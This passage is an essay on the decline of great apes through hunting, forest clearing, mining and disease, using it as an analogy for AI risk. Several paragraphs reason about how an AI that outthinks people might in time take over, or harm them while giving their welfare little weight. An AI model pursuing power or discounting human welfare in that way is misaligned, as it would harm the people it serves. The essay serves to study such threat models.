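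The dates don't fit the hunting explanation perfectly. Genetic data put the decline in Sumatra at about 24,000 years ago, roughly when the coldest phase of the ice age began and some 12,000 years before the bone points spread. Spehar and colleagues conclude that there was a mixture of causes, with hunting a major one, and that seems right. Drought had probably broken up orangutan populations many times before, but this time there were hunters who could stop the remaining groups from recovering.

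Borneo also has forests that look suitable for orangutans but contain none, and nomadic hunters such as the Punan ranged through some of them in recent centuries. Conservationists have released captive orangutans into such forests, and many have survived, though estimates of three-year survival range from 27% to 90%. If hunting did empty these forests, small bands with blowguns did more damage there than settled rice farmers, who hunted mostly around their fields.

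Hunting does not always end this way. *Specialized rainforest hunting by Homo sapiens ~45,000 years ago* describes a cave in Sri Lanka where people lived largely on monkeys and giant squirrels from about 45,000 to 4,000 years ago, apparently without exhausting them. Monkeys breed much faster than orangutans, so they can replace losses that would wipe out an ape population.

The decline in Borneo came later. Sharma, Arora and colleagues (2012), in *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans*, compared 12 genetic markers in 126 orangutans from six sites. Every site showed a collapse, which the team dated to between 2,000 and 200 years ago. They pooled animals from separate groups to test whether isolation alone could have produced the signal, and concluded that it contributed but wasn't enough to explain it. The method gives dates in generations,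 so the dates in years depend on the assumed length of a generation. Fifty generations are 400 years at eight years each, the figure used in an earlier study, but 1,250 years at 25, which fits field observations better. Farming is a plausible cause, but Sharma and colleagues could not rule out climate.

Colonial rule probably made things worse. Guns became easier to get, and the suppression of headhunting made forest travel safer. In some places people wanted orangutan skulls to replace the human ones their rituals had required. Naturalists' records suggest that people now meet Bornean orangutans about a sixth as often as in the 1850s, when Alfred Russel Wallace collected specimens in Borneo. The animals may have become shyer, but *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* argues that this cannot explain the whole drop. Orangutans have little chance to learn to avoid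 hunters, because they mostly live alone and rarely see another one shot, and a hunter usually kills the one he spots.

### Why the harm came late

Large populations of gorillas and chimpanzees lasted through nearly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* in Africa, which gives some support to the view that human intelligence was harmless to apes until technology and demand caught up with it. David Chapman's remark that people were long no more powerful than chimpanzees also fits that period in Africa fairly well. Neither claim fits Southeast Asia, where hunters with technology as simple as bone-tipped spears probably helped to clear orangutans from most of their range.

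The other reading is that intelligence made the collapse likely, and the delay was just the time people needed to build on it. Human brains have not grown much in 300,000 years, so people with roughly the same brains invented everything from the bone point to the chainsaw. After the ice age, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years, so farming was probably not a fluke. Industry is harder to judge, because it started only once and then spread. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours but never developed farming or industry. Better weapons and farming look like a probable result of human abilities once the climate allowed, while the industrial demand of the last 75 years may have depended more on luck.

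If capability is harmless without the means and the motive to use it, people could live safely alongside AI that outthinks them for as long as they controlled its access to money, machinery and weapons, and growing access would be the warning sign. If capability makes a takeover likely in time, a period without harm is much weaker evidence of safety. Someone in Southeast Asia 50,000 years ago could have pointed out that modern humans had lived beside orangutans for some 20,000 years and that orangutans were still widespread. Similarly, if a dangerous AI would need ten years to do visible harm, people would see no harm in the first two years whether or not the AI was dangerous.

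Although economic growth has sped up greatly, it is no better than years for measuring the delay, because it is a poor guide even to the fate of the apes. World output probably grew by less than 0.1% a year for most of the farming era, doubling in over 700 years. It now grows by about 3% a year and doubles in about 23. But a new weapon or a guarded park mattered more to a given ape population than the size of the economy. Orangutans lost most of their range when the human economy was hardly growing, whereas the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes rose from about 250 in the 1980s to about 450 in 2013, while world output more than doubled.

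Human growth was also slow for reasons that may not apply to AI. Children take nearly two decades to raise and teach, and for most of history knowledge travelled no faster than a person could walk or sail. Copying software avoids both delays, although the chips and power stations it runs on still take years to build. An AI would also start in a world that already has factories, markets and guns, so it wouldn't have to repeat the 12,000 years people took to get from bone-tipped spears to that point.

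## Forest clearing, logging, mining and roads

Since 1950, industrial demand has harmed the great apes mainly because companies and farmers open up their forests to supply buyers in distant cities with palm oil, timber or metal. Hardly anyone in these trades wants anything from the apes themselves, so this is the closest match to the harm that people fear from an AI with no malice towards anyone.

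### From a price to a smaller population

Forest clearing for mining usually starts with a rise in price, because a higher gold price makes more ore worth digging. The Martabe gold mine in northern Sumatra should produce about 60,000 ounces in 2026, worth $280 million, or nearly $4,700 an ounce, according to *World's rarest great ape extinction threat from looming goldmine and dam expansion*, a press release from the campaign group Mighty Earth.

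To mine, log or plant on public land, a company needs a concession, a government's permission to use a defined area for a stated purpose. A map of concessions therefore gives early warning of where forest will be lost. *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* divides the land where Bornean orangutans still lived by who controlled it. Protected areas covered 22%, logging concessions 29%, oil palm concessions 19% and timber plantation concessions 6%. The remaining 24% was unprotected and outside any concession. If the oil palm and timber plantation companies cleared their concessions and people also cleared the unprotected land outside them, 49% of the range would lose its forest.

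Huang He, China's consul general in Medan, defended a dam in Sumatran orangutan forest by saying that its builders needed a road first and had followed Indonesian law, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia*. A road takes up little land, but it lets in people who have nothing to do with the original project. *Primates in peril*, a review covering Brazil, Madagascar, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, describes how mining draws migrants into forests, where some settle, log illegally and hunt.

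Chimpanzees and gorillas can react differently to roads. *Monitoring Great Ape and Elephant Abundance at Large Spatial Scales* reports a survey of a national park in the Republic of Congo and the logging concessions around it. Chimpanzees were more common farther from roads and villages, but gorilla density hardly changed with distance. Hunters in most of the area didn't seem to target apes, so the chimpanzees may have been avoiding disturbance in general.

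Clearing breaks the forest into pieces. A female orangutan ranges over roughly 500–850 hectares and a male over about 2,500. Different trees fruit at different times, so an animal that loses part of its range may go hungry for part of the year even if the rest is untouched. It can move in among its neighbours, who also need the fruit, or eat crops and risk being shot.

A fragment also has to hold enough animals for the population to survive. Conservationists often treat 100 orangutans as the minimum. Based on figures in *Extreme rainfall further endangers the world's rarest great ape* (Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues, 2026), the density in the Tapanuli orangutan's main forest works out at about 0.8 animals per square kilometre. At that density, 100 orangutans need about 120 square kilometres of connected forest. A road through the middle of a 200-square-kilometre forest removes almost no trees,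 but it can split a large enough population into two that are both too small.

### What each use of land leaves behind

| Land use | What people remove | What they leave for apes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-felling | Every tree, often to make room for fast-growing pulpwood | Almost no food or nest sites for years |
| Selective logging | The biggest trees of a few valuable species | Most of the forest, with a broken canopy and a network of roads |
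| Oil palm | The whole forest, for decades | Palm fruit and shoots, and a few patches of trees to nest in |
| Smallholder farming | Small plots, a few at a time | A patchwork of crops, regrowth and old trees, with people close by |
| Mining | Trees and soil at the pit, waste dumps and roads | The surrounding forest, with noise, polluted water and new settlers |

Selective logging does the least damage per hectare, although it isn't harmless. *Primates in peril* explains that the gaps it leaves in the canopy dry out the forest below, which kills more trees and makes ground fires more common. Still, surveyors have found that orangutans can persist where logging is light, and *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia* puts more than 75% of Borneo's wild orangutans in forests that were being exploited for timber.

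Evidence from Cameroon looks worse for logging. *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* places about 63% of the good chimpanzee habitat inside the park and only 8.4% in the neighbouring logging concessions. That doesn't prove that logging caused the difference, since the government may have put the park where the habitat was already best.

*First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* attributes most of the island's outright forest loss to conversion inside plantation concessions, and much less to logging inside natural-forest concessions. *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* reports that Borneo lost 39% of its rainforest between 1973 and 2010, including 98,730 square kilometres of prime orangutan habitat, an area larger than Portugal.

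### Orangutans that vanished from standing forest

In *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans*, Maria Voigt, Serge Wich and colleagues (2018) examined whether forest clearing explained all the losses. They pooled ground and aerial surveys from 1999 to 2015, which had recorded 36,555 nests. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted orangutan density from the year and from conditions such as climate, forest type and human pressure, and used it to estimate densities in the many places nobody had surveyed. Finally, they compared the predicted densities with satellite maps of land use to see what had happened to the forest where numbers fell.

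By the best estimate, Borneo lost 148,500 orangutans in 16 years. An estimated 57,000 to 105,000 remained in 2016, which would mean a loss of between 59% and 72%. Even the more cautious figure of 100,000 in the paper's title implies a loss of roughly half. A population that halves in 16 years shrinks by just over 4% a year, about twice the fastest rate at which orangutan numbers can grow. Only 38 of the 64 separate groups still had more than 100 animals.

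Orangutan density fell fastest where people cleared the land, but far more orangutans disappeared from selectively logged and untouched forest, because most of them lived there, even though the decline was slower. Suppose that 10,000 orangutans live on land that companies clear and 200,000 live in forest that stays standing. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second die, 9,000 orangutans are lost from the cleared land and 80,000 from the standing forest.

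Voigt and colleagues infer that something besides land use was killing orangutans. Their abstract, reproduced by TABLE, calls the result consistent with studies that found hunting to be a major cause. In The Leakey Foundation's *In 16 years Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans*, Wich says orangutans can survive to some extent in a mix of forest and plantations, "but only when they are not killed." iDiv (2018), the German biodiversity research centre where Voigt worked, called for more research into why people kill them.

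Much of the standing forest had not been surveyed, so the estimate of orangutan losses there comes from the model. That estimate is too high if orangutans were doing better in remote forest than at the surveyed sites in ways the model's variables didn't capture. The broad finding would hold despite a sizeable error of this kind, because so many more orangutans lived in standing forest. The finding also weakens the usual account of harm as a side effect. Palm oil and timber companies opened much of the forest, but many of the orangutans probably died because people shot them.

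### How many African apes live near mines

Jessica Junker and colleagues (2024) did a similar overlay for Africa in *Threat of mining to African great apes*. They took the locations of working and planned industrial mines in 17 countries and drew two zones around each. The inner zone reached 10 kilometres, to cover direct effects such as habitat destruction, noise and light, and the outer zone reached 50 kilometres, to cover indirect effects such as new roads and the people who use them. They laid these zones over a map of estimated ape density and added up the apes inside.

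About 178,800 apes, or 34% of the African total, lived in mining areas or within 50 kilometres of them, according to Altiorem's summary, *Threat of mining to African great apes*. Only 3% faced direct effects. The overlap between mining and ape habitat was greatest in West Africa. In Guinea, mining could affect up to 83% of the apes, or more than 23,000 chimpanzees, according to EcoWatch's *Africa's 'Mining Boom' Threatens More Than a Third of Its Great Apes*.

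These apes are "exposed" to mining only in the sense that they live near a mine or the site of a planned one. A chimpanzee 45 kilometres from a pit may never meet a miner. The number of apes counted as exposed also depends heavily on the distance chosen, because a circle with a 50-kilometre radius has 25 times the area of one with a 10-kilometre radius.

*Reconsidering priorities for forest conservation when considering the threats of mining* uses a different cutoff for small-scale mines in eastern Congo: 20 kilometres, a distance that officials and conservation managers agreed on at a workshop. It assumes that the damage falls in a straight line from 100% at the mine to zero at the cutoff. Averaged over the whole circle, the damage is one-third of the maximum. So if apes were spread evenly around a single mine, 300 exposed apes would count as 100 fully affected ones.

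The exposure figure could also understate the harm from mining, since it covers only industrial mines. The dataset for eastern Congo lists more than 2,400 small-scale sites, many of them hours on foot from the nearest village. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* recounts how armed groups there have fought for access to mines during the decades when Grauer's gorillas declined.

To estimate how many of the apes exposed to mining die because of it, researchers would need to count apes before and after a mine opened, and over the same period in similar forest without a mine. They can't do this in most places because 97% of the mining areas have no ape survey data.

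### The Tapanuli orangutan

The Tapanuli orangutan lives almost entirely in Batang Toru, a highland forest in northern Sumatra. According to Terra Daily, development elsewhere pushed the surviving animals into the highlands, which aren't their preferred habitat. They live in three blocks, and most are in the western one, which covers 712 square kilometres. Wich told Mongabay that a major road now largely cuts the western block off from the eastern one, and he suggested building wildlife bridges over it (*Climate-fueled landslides killed an estimated 58 Tapanuli orangutans, study finds*, 2026).

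Between 2000 and 2023, Batang Toru lost 7,659 hectares of forest, or about 5%, according to the University of Queensland's *Multiple threats endanger the world's rarest great ape*. The loss sped up after 2012, around the time three large extractive projects began. Agincourt Resources, owned by the Indonesian conglomerate Astra, has run the Martabe mine since 2012. North Sumatra Hydro Energy has destroyed around 350 hectares of rainforest along 13 kilometres of river for a 510-megawatt dam it is building, according to Rainforest Rescue's *Construction of dam in Batang Toru forest stopped*.

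By area alone, each project looks minor. At the western block's average density, 350 hectares would hold about three orangutans. The whole mining site, about 900 hectares according to Agincourt Resources (2025), would hold seven, and its planned 50-hectare pit would hold less than half an orangutan. The mine's British parent company, Jardine Matheson, could therefore cite an assessment that found minimal long-term impact from its exploration and planned development, as it did in Mongabay's *Indonesian gold mine expanding in wrong direction into orangutan habitat* (2024).

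Population models suggest that sustained extra losses of more than 1% a year would eventually wipe out the species. In the western block, 1% is about six animals. Several small projects can together cause losses that large, especially if they block the routes between groups or bring in people who shoot orangutans.

Then came Cyclone Senyar. Between 23 and 28 November 2025, 564 millimetres of rain fell on the western block, more than 200 of them on each of two days. Meijaard and colleagues reached the estimate of 58 deaths in three steps:

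1. They compared satellite images from before and after the storm and marked every spot that had changed from forest to bare soil. This gave 50,185 scars covering 7,419 hectares. They raised the total to 8,303, give or take 1,760, because checks showed that the map had missed some.
2. They multiplied the area of each scar by the density of orangutans in its one-kilometre square, taken from a model published in 2016. The sum was 58.
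3. They assumed that every orangutan in the path of a landslide died, since the slides were sudden, steep and ran straight into streams.

Multiplying the western block's average density by the mapped area gives about 61 deaths instead of 58, so the detail of the density map made little difference. The size of the population before the storm matters most. The 2016 model's estimate was 581, but the true number could have been from 180 to 1,201. Scaling the deaths in proportion gives a range from 58 × 180/581 = 18 to 58 × 1,201/581 = 120. This range covers only the uncertainty about how many orangutans there were, and still assumes that none of those caught in a slide escaped.

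When the researchers published, the press had reported only one dead orangutan, which had apparently drowned, although bodies under a landslide would be hard to find. Forestry officials questioned the conclusions when one of the researchers presented them. The toll could also rise, because the researchers expect the landslide scars to provide almost no food for five to ten years. A toll in the dozens seems likely, but the estimate of 58 is much less certain than its precision suggests. If it is right, the storm killed as many orangutans in the western block as ten years of losses at 1% a year would.

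By the best estimate, the storm destroyed more forest in under a week than Batang Toru lost between 2000 and 2023. Most of the landslides were in primary forest, so local clearing explains little of the damage there. People contributed less directly. A rapid study of the storm estimated that climate change had made such rainfall 9–50% heavier in the region, and people had already confined the species to a few steep hills.

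Agincourt had begun an access road for the new pit earlier that month. On 27 November, while the rain was still falling, it announced that the pit would go ahead. In January 2026 the government said it would revoke the permits of 28 companies, including the operators of the mine and the dam. According to the Jakarta Post's *Martabe compromise* (2026), the energy ministry objected that revoking contracts could lead to international arbitration and scare off investors, and the mine and dam operators kept their licences in return for fines of about 200 billion rupiah (nearly $12 million) each, plus the cost of restoration. Mighty Earth calculates that the mine's fine was about 4% of its expected revenue for the year. In October, *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk* (Hanung, 2026) reported that businesses were still breaking up the Tapanuli orangutan's habitat.

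### Whether "indifference" is the right word

Suppose a project brings a gain *B* and does harm *H* to apes, and the person deciding gives that harm a weight *w*. The project goes ahead if *B* is greater than *w* × *H*. This can happen because the person doesn't know about the harm and takes *H* to be zero (ignorance), because they give the harm no weight, so *w* is zero (disregard), or because they give it some weight but decide that the gain is worth more (accepted harm). People often say that the apes are victims of human indifference, and that an AI could be indifferent to people in the same way. Strictly, being indifferent to something means giving it no weight, so only disregard is indifference.

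Shoppers buying biscuits often don't know which forest the palm oil came from, and nobody has counted the apes near many African mines. In Batang Toru, some ignorance has persisted because outsiders couldn't get the data. The Council on Ethics (2024), which advises Norway's sovereign wealth fund, could not assess the gold mine's conservation measures because the Indonesian government restricted access to the studies. A conservation task force had an agreement to help the mine reduce its impact, but it collapsed in 2022. Mongabay's *Bid to mitigate gold mine's impact on orangutans hit by stonewalling* (2024) reports that the task force blamed the company for rushing to rubber-stamp the process, while Jardine Matheson blamed legal limits on sharing data.

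The mine opened in 2012, before scientists had described the Tapanuli orangutan, but by 2025 everyone involved knew about the species. Agincourt paused the new pit for two years of consultation and attached conditions to it, such as monitoring and keeping orangutan habitats connected. In announcing the decision, Jardine Matheson (2025) said that Agincourt saw it as "their responsibility to help protect the Tapanuli orangutan". If we take that statement at face value, the company knowingly accepted some harm to the orangutans, and so did the government when it decided to trade licences for fines.

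A less charitable reading is that the company's own *w* is zero, and it protects orangutans only as far as investors and campaigners insist, because they have made the harm costly to the company. The two readings are hard to tell apart while anyone is watching. The difference would show if the pressure stopped, because only a company that gave the apes some weight of its own would still avoid harm that cost little to avoid.

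Each attitude needs a different remedy. A survey can cure ignorance, but it won't change the behavior of someone who already knows about the apes and doesn't care. Large enough fines and boycotts work both on people who don't care and on people who care but value something else more, though a fine of 4% of a year's revenue evidently wasn't large enough. For the comparison with AI, the most worrying attitude is caring but valuing something else more. The Tapanuli orangutan lost habitat to people who knew it was there and said they wanted it to survive, so an AI that gave human welfare some weight could still do people great harm if it valued something else more.

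## Ebola and diseases caught from people

Infectious disease has killed great apes on a scale comparable to hunting and forest clearing. Some of the infections came from scientists and tourists, who wanted the apes to survive and often did not know they were carrying anything dangerous.

### How infections reach apes

Chimpanzees and gorillas share about 98% of their genetic material with humans, according to The Week's *Chimpanzees are dying of human diseases*, so a virus that can enter human cells can often enter theirs. *An ounce of prevention is better* (Gogarten, Düx and colleagues, 2024) reports that human respiratory viruses can infect apes and spread through a group without mutating first. Apes also tend to become sicker than people. *Common cold viruses circulating in children threaten wild chimpanzees* (Weary, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people evolved some resistance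 over thousands of years of living with these viruses, whereas chimpanzees had no such history.

The similarity is close enough to have confused scientists about which species a virus came from. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) is a leading cause of pneumonia in human babies, but according to *Human-Borne Pathogens*, researchers first described it in a colony of laboratory chimpanzees and named it the "Chimpanzee Coryza Agent" (coryza is a cold).

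*Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes* (Ryan and Walsh, 2011) sorts ape infections by whether they normally persist in humans, other forest animals, or the apes themselves. Ebola usually reaches apes from other wildlife, possibly bats, though biologists still haven't identified its normal host. At Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire, a form of anthrax that lives in the forest causes close to 40% of mammal deaths. The source of an infection determines what people can do about it. Masks on tourists can keep human colds from reaching gorillas, but they can't prevent infections that gorillas catch from other wildlife.

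### The gorillas of Lossi

The best measurements of Ebola's effect on apes come from the Lossi sanctuary in the Republic of Congo, and are reported in *Ebola Outbreak Killed 5000 Gorillas* (Bermejo, Rodríguez-Teijeiro and colleagues, 2006). The team began habituating gorillas there in 1995, which means visiting them until they tolerate people nearby. By 2002 the team knew 143 gorillas in ten groups. That October, dead gorillas and chimpanzees began to appear. The team found 32 carcasses in four months, and nine of the 12 tested had Ebola. By January 2003, 130 of the 143 gorillas had disappeared. The team then began following seven more groups with 95 members, and a second wave killed 91 of them within four months.

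In the second wave, deaths moved from one group to the next about every 11 days, close to the 12-day course of the disease. The gorillas were therefore probably infecting one another, so the epidemic could spread without repeated contact with bats or other carriers.

To estimate the total toll, Bermejo and colleagues compared nest counts on either side of a sharp boundary. Surveyors found 96% fewer gorilla nests to the west, an area of at least 2,700 square kilometres, than to the east. The team assumed that the west had once held 2.2 gorillas per square kilometre, half the density typical of the sanctuary. That implies 5,940 gorillas before the outbreak, of which a 96% loss would be about 5,700. The team put the toll at about 5,500, with a minimum of 3,500, and the paper's title rounds the estimate down to 5,000.

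The deaths among known gorillas are much better evidence than this total, which is accurate only if the west resembled the east before Ebola arrived. Hunting doesn't explain the difference, because hunters were less active in the west. Known gorillas also died at a similar rate in Odzala-Kokoua National Park, where researchers had identified 377 of them by watching a swampy clearing. *How Ebola Impacts Genetics of Western Lowland Gorilla Populations* puts mortality in the 2004 outbreak there at 95%.

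Ryan and Walsh write that Ebola killed roughly a third of the world's gorillas in two decades. That figure is uncertain because researchers have usually not established the cause of mass ape deaths in the region, as *Spatial and Temporal Dynamics of a Mortality Event* points out. Nobody has confirmed an Ebola outbreak in wild apes since 2005.

### Telling Ebola from hunting

Ebola's death toll among apes is much harder to estimate across a whole country. In *Catastrophic ape decline in western equatorial Africa*, Walsh, Abernethy and colleagues compared nest surveys of Gabon from 1981–1983 with their own from 1998–2002. They estimated that gorillas and chimpanzees together declined by 56%, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%. Gabon still had about 80% of its original forest, so deforestation could not explain the decline. The true loss may have been greater, because the later teams surveyed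 places they expected to be rich in wildlife.

Walsh and colleagues separated the effects of hunting and Ebola partly by geography. Hunters supplying the meat trade work near roads and towns, while Ebola had hit remote forest hardest. Distance from the nearest big town explained 61% of the variation in how often surveyors met groups of nests. Adding distance from the nearest human Ebola outbreak raised this only to 63%. The team concluded that commercial hunting, made easier by logging roads, was the main cause of the decline up to 2000, but that Ebola had come to rival it. The small increase may understate Ebola's effect, because an epidemic among apes in a roadless forest may never infect a person and so never appear on a map of human outbreaks.

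Minkébé, a roadless forest of 32,000 square kilometres in northern Gabon, is the clearest case. In 1991 surveyors counted 75 groups of ape nests along 20 kilometres of forest. By 2000, surveyors had walked more than 2,700 kilometres and found only 91, about 99% fewer per kilometre. The 1991 rate was among the highest ever published for the region, so the comparison probably exaggerates the loss. Still, hunters reported finding large numbers of dead apes. In other remote parts of Gabon, apes were scarce but elephant dung was still plentiful, which suggests that something other than hunters had killed the apes.

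Ebola counts against the strongest form of the claim that the apes' fate depends on people, because it killed thousands of gorillas in forests with little human activity. But people do affect whether the survivors recover. Apes breed so slowly that they can't rebuild their numbers while hunters keep killing them.

### Human colds at Taï

In May 1999 all 32 chimpanzees in one of the study communities at Taï began sneezing, coughing or breathing hard, and six of them died. Researchers had been getting chimpanzees in the park used to people since 1982. Köndgen and colleagues (2008) tested tissue from animals that had died in this outbreak and later ones, and found two common human viruses, RSV and human metapneumovirus, according to the Max Planck Society's *Great Apes endangered by human viruses*. The strains closely matched those then infecting people as far away as China and Argentina, so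 the chimpanzees had probably caught them from people not long before. Bacteria then infected the weakened animals and killed them, as often happens in severe human cases.

The biologist Tony Goldberg called this an epidemiological "smoking gun". In *Commentary on "Pandemic Human Viruses Cause Decline of Endangered Great Apes"* (2008), he noted that the outbreaks at Taï had become deadlier as researchers watched the chimpanzees more intensively. But he also asked why Taï had suffered so badly when a Ugandan chimpanzee community that tourists had visited since the early 1990s remained large and healthy. Weary and colleagues cite a later study in which the number of coughing chimpanzees did not rise with the number of researchers in the forest. The viruses clearly came from people, but it is less clear how much each extra visit raises the risk.

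The harm here came from ignorance. The researchers wanted the chimpanzees to live, but for years they had no proof that human colds could kill the animals. A well-meaning AI could harm people in the same way if it understood human bodies or societies less well than it thought. Once the researchers knew, they had little reason to carry on as before, unlike a mining company, and they adopted hygiene rules that made their work slower and harder.

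### How long recovery takes

A group that loses half its members has to double to regain its old size, which takes 35 years at 2% growth and 23 years at 3%. If an outbreak kills a share *d* of a group and the group then grows at a yearly rate *r*, recovery takes ln(1/(1 − *d*)) ÷ ln(1 + *r*) years. The table applies this formula to the two Ebola epidemics and to outbreaks of human viruses that Weary and colleagues list.

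| Apes | Virus | Share that died | Years to recover at 2% | Years to recover at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas, Odzala-Kokoua, 2004 | Ebola | 95% | About 150 | About 100 |
| Gorillas, Lossi, 2002–03 | Ebola | 91% | About 120 | About 80 |
| Bonobos, DR Congo, 2014 | RSV | 40% | 26 | 17 |
| Chimpanzees, Taï, 1999 | RSV | 19% | 11 | 7 |
| Chimpanzees, Ngogo, Uganda, 2016–17 | Metapneumovirus | 12% | 6 | 4 |
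| Chimpanzees, Kanyawara, Uganda, 2013 | Rhinovirus C | 9% | 5 | 3 |

Ryan and Walsh think that chimpanzee populations can grow by only about 2% a year, and gorilla populations by 3.7% at best. To allow for crowding, they multiply each year's growth by (1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of gorillas and *K* is the number the forest can support. For an initial population of 320 gorillas in a forest with room for 400, they calculated that even at the most favourable growth rate, recovery would take 131 years after a 96% loss and nearly 50 years after a 50% loss.

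Human colds kill a much smaller share of a group than Ebola does, but they recur more often. A chimpanzee community growing at 2% a year needs just over five years to recover from an outbreak that kills a tenth of its members, so a community that had such an outbreak every five years would not grow. Between 1999 and 2009, the three habituated communities at Taï had seven respiratory outbreaks, five of them fatal.

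### Masks, distance and vaccines

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) advises people to stay out of the forest when they feel ill and to keep at least 10 metres from apes. New visitors should first spend 14 days in quarantine. In practice, the rules vary by site. At Taï, staff are vaccinated, wait five days in a separate camp before going near the chimpanzees, wear masks and carry their own faeces out of the forest.

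The best evidence that such rules work comes from Ngogo, where a metapneumovirus outbreak killed 25 of nearly 200 chimpanzees. Researchers then began wearing masks and keeping farther away, and later added a week's quarantine. Mittan (2025), in *Masking, distancing and quarantines keep chimps safe from human disease, study shows*, reports that the chimpanzees coughed 1.73% of the time before the stricter rules, 0.356% after the masks and distancing, and 0.075% after the quarantine, a drop of almost four-fifths each time. The rules may account for only part of the fall, because coughing would have eased after a severe epidemic anyway and there was no comparison group whose observers kept to the old rules.

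Rules that depend on people noticing their own symptoms fail when an infected person has none. Weary and colleagues repeatedly swabbed 234 children and 30 adult forest workers living around Kibale National Park, which includes Ngogo. Children were much more likely than adults to carry a respiratory infection, and human infections peaked in June and September, when pupils went back to school. But two-thirds of the adults' positive swabs came from people with no symptoms at the time. A forest worker can therefore catch a cold from a child and carry it to the chimpanzees without feeling ill.

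The newest evidence comes from western lowland gorillas in the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. In *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas*, Jochum, Singa-Niatou and colleagues (2026) investigated three habituated groups in which 22 of 29 gorillas fell ill in late 2019. One group had one type of RSV and the other two had a different type, so people must have introduced the virus at least twice. All the gorillas recovered.

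Tourists are harder to manage than staff. Jochum and colleagues and Weary and colleagues both describe visitors' poor compliance with the rules as a problem, and The Week mentions YouTube videos of gorilla tourists who ignore them. The videos aren't evidence of how common this is, because people are most likely to film and post the closest encounters. Ape tourism has also kept growing in popularity since 2015, according to *An update on great ape population health, disease control and outbreak response* (Gilardi, Düx and colleagues, 2025). About two-thirds of mountain gorillas are now used to people, and in October 2026 a Ugandan wildlife official named human disease as one of the biggest threats to them, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

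Goldberg proposed vaccinating wild apes, perhaps with bait, and giving up the idea of the "pristine ape" that people should leave alone. There may be little alternative for Ebola, since nobody can keep the virus out of the forest. *Projecting the impact of an ebola virus outbreak on endangered mountain gorillas* (Zimmerman, Hardgrove and colleagues, 2023) simulated an epidemic among the 607 mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes, beginning with a single infected animal. Without vaccination, only about a fifth survived. Vaccinating half the habituated gorillas beforehand raised survival to 59%, and vaccinating them three weeks after the first animal became infectious raised it to 56%. But vets would struggle to vaccinate more than 250 gorillas that quickly, and apes remember an injection from a blowpipe and become warier of people. The results also depend heavily on how often gorilla groups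 meet. A large epidemic became unlikely only when they met at less than 37% of the estimated rate.

In May 2026 Congo's health ministry announced a human outbreak of the Bundibugyo type of Ebola, which has no approved vaccine. By 10 June there were 676 confirmed cases in the east of the country, according to Gavi's *Are gorillas in the DRC at risk amid the human Ebola outbreak?* (2026), though none of the affected areas overlapped gorilla habitat. Rangers in Virunga National Park set up checkpoints to screen visitors, as Emanuel (2026) reports in *A park famed for rare gorillas gears up to fight Ebola*. At that point nobody had recorded Ebola in an eastern gorilla.

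### Whether the visitors do more good than harm

Köndgen and colleagues also weighed the deaths from human viruses against the protection that researchers and tourists gave the chimpanzees at Taï. Repeated surveys found less poaching activity around the research site. Chimpanzee densities there and at a nearby tourist site were much higher than the team expected, given how easily poachers could reach both places. The Max Planck Society reports that this protection outweighed the substantial number of deaths from disease.

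That conclusion is plausible, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Researchers tend to choose sites with many chimpanzees, so densities might have been higher there anyway. The result also depends on how much poaching there would otherwise have been. The visitors did more good than harm because they deterred poachers, and in a forest without poachers the same infections could have made their presence a net loss for the chimpanzees. Masks and quarantine help in either case, because they reduce the risk of infection without weakening the deterrent to poachers.

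## Hunting, killing and capture, and the motives behind ape deaths

Most people who kill an ape want to eat it or sell it. Some hunters sell body parts as medicine, and some shoot mothers so they can sell the infants as pets. Farmers kill apes that raid their crops, and people who meet a large ape in the forest sometimes kill it out of fear. Apes also die in snares, the wire nooses that hunters set for pigs and antelopes. National laws forbid killing great apes wherever they live, so people who kill them have good reason to hide it.

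### Asking villagers what they had killed

*Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia* (Meijaard, Buchori and colleagues, 2011) gave the first figures on orangutan killing for the Indonesian part of Borneo. In 2008 and 2009 interviewers questioned 6,983 people in 687 villages, a random 40% of those in the orangutan's range outside certain national parks. They also asked each person to name the animals in a set of photographs. About one in six couldn't reliably tell an orangutan from other primates, so the team excluded their answers.

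Of the 4,732 reliable respondents who answered the question, 232 (4.9%) said they had killed an orangutan. Most reported killing one or two in their lives, but one reported killing 100.

Such answers are hard to turn into a yearly total because several neighbours may describe the same dead animal. People in Kalimantan had killed about 1,750 orangutans in the previous year if every report was about a different animal, or about 785 if everyone in a village knew about the same killings. The hunters' own lifetime tallies imply a long-run average of about 2,540 a year. All three figures depend on people telling the truth about a crime, and some hunters may have exaggerated their kills.

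Many people didn't believe the results. A forestry ministry spokesman called them "bombastic", and representatives of the Dayak, Borneo's indigenous peoples, said such killings hardly ever happened (Davis, Mengersen and colleagues, 2013, *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans*). But the killings could be as common as estimated and still seem rare to villagers. The estimates for that year average one orangutan per village every one to two years across the 1,717 villages in the range. The same villages may kill a thousand times as many pigs, deer and monkeys, so orangutan hunting could easily seem negligible.

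### How little hunting is enough

Hunting shrinks a population when the share hunters take each year, *h*, is greater than *r*, the share by which births exceed natural deaths. The population then halves in about ln 2 ÷ (*h* − *r*) years. The 2% limit on *r* for orangutans is generous because, according to *Conservation Strategies for Orangutans*, very few wild populations probably reach it. The table also uses Ryan and Walsh's upper limit of 3.7% for gorillas.

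| Natural growth (*r*) | Hunters take 1% | Hunters take 2% | Hunters take 3% | Hunters take 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (orangutans in poorer forest, assumed) | No change | Halves in 69 years | Halves in 35 years | Halves in 17 years |
| 2% (orangutans at best) | Grows | No change | Halves in 69 years | Halves in 23 years |
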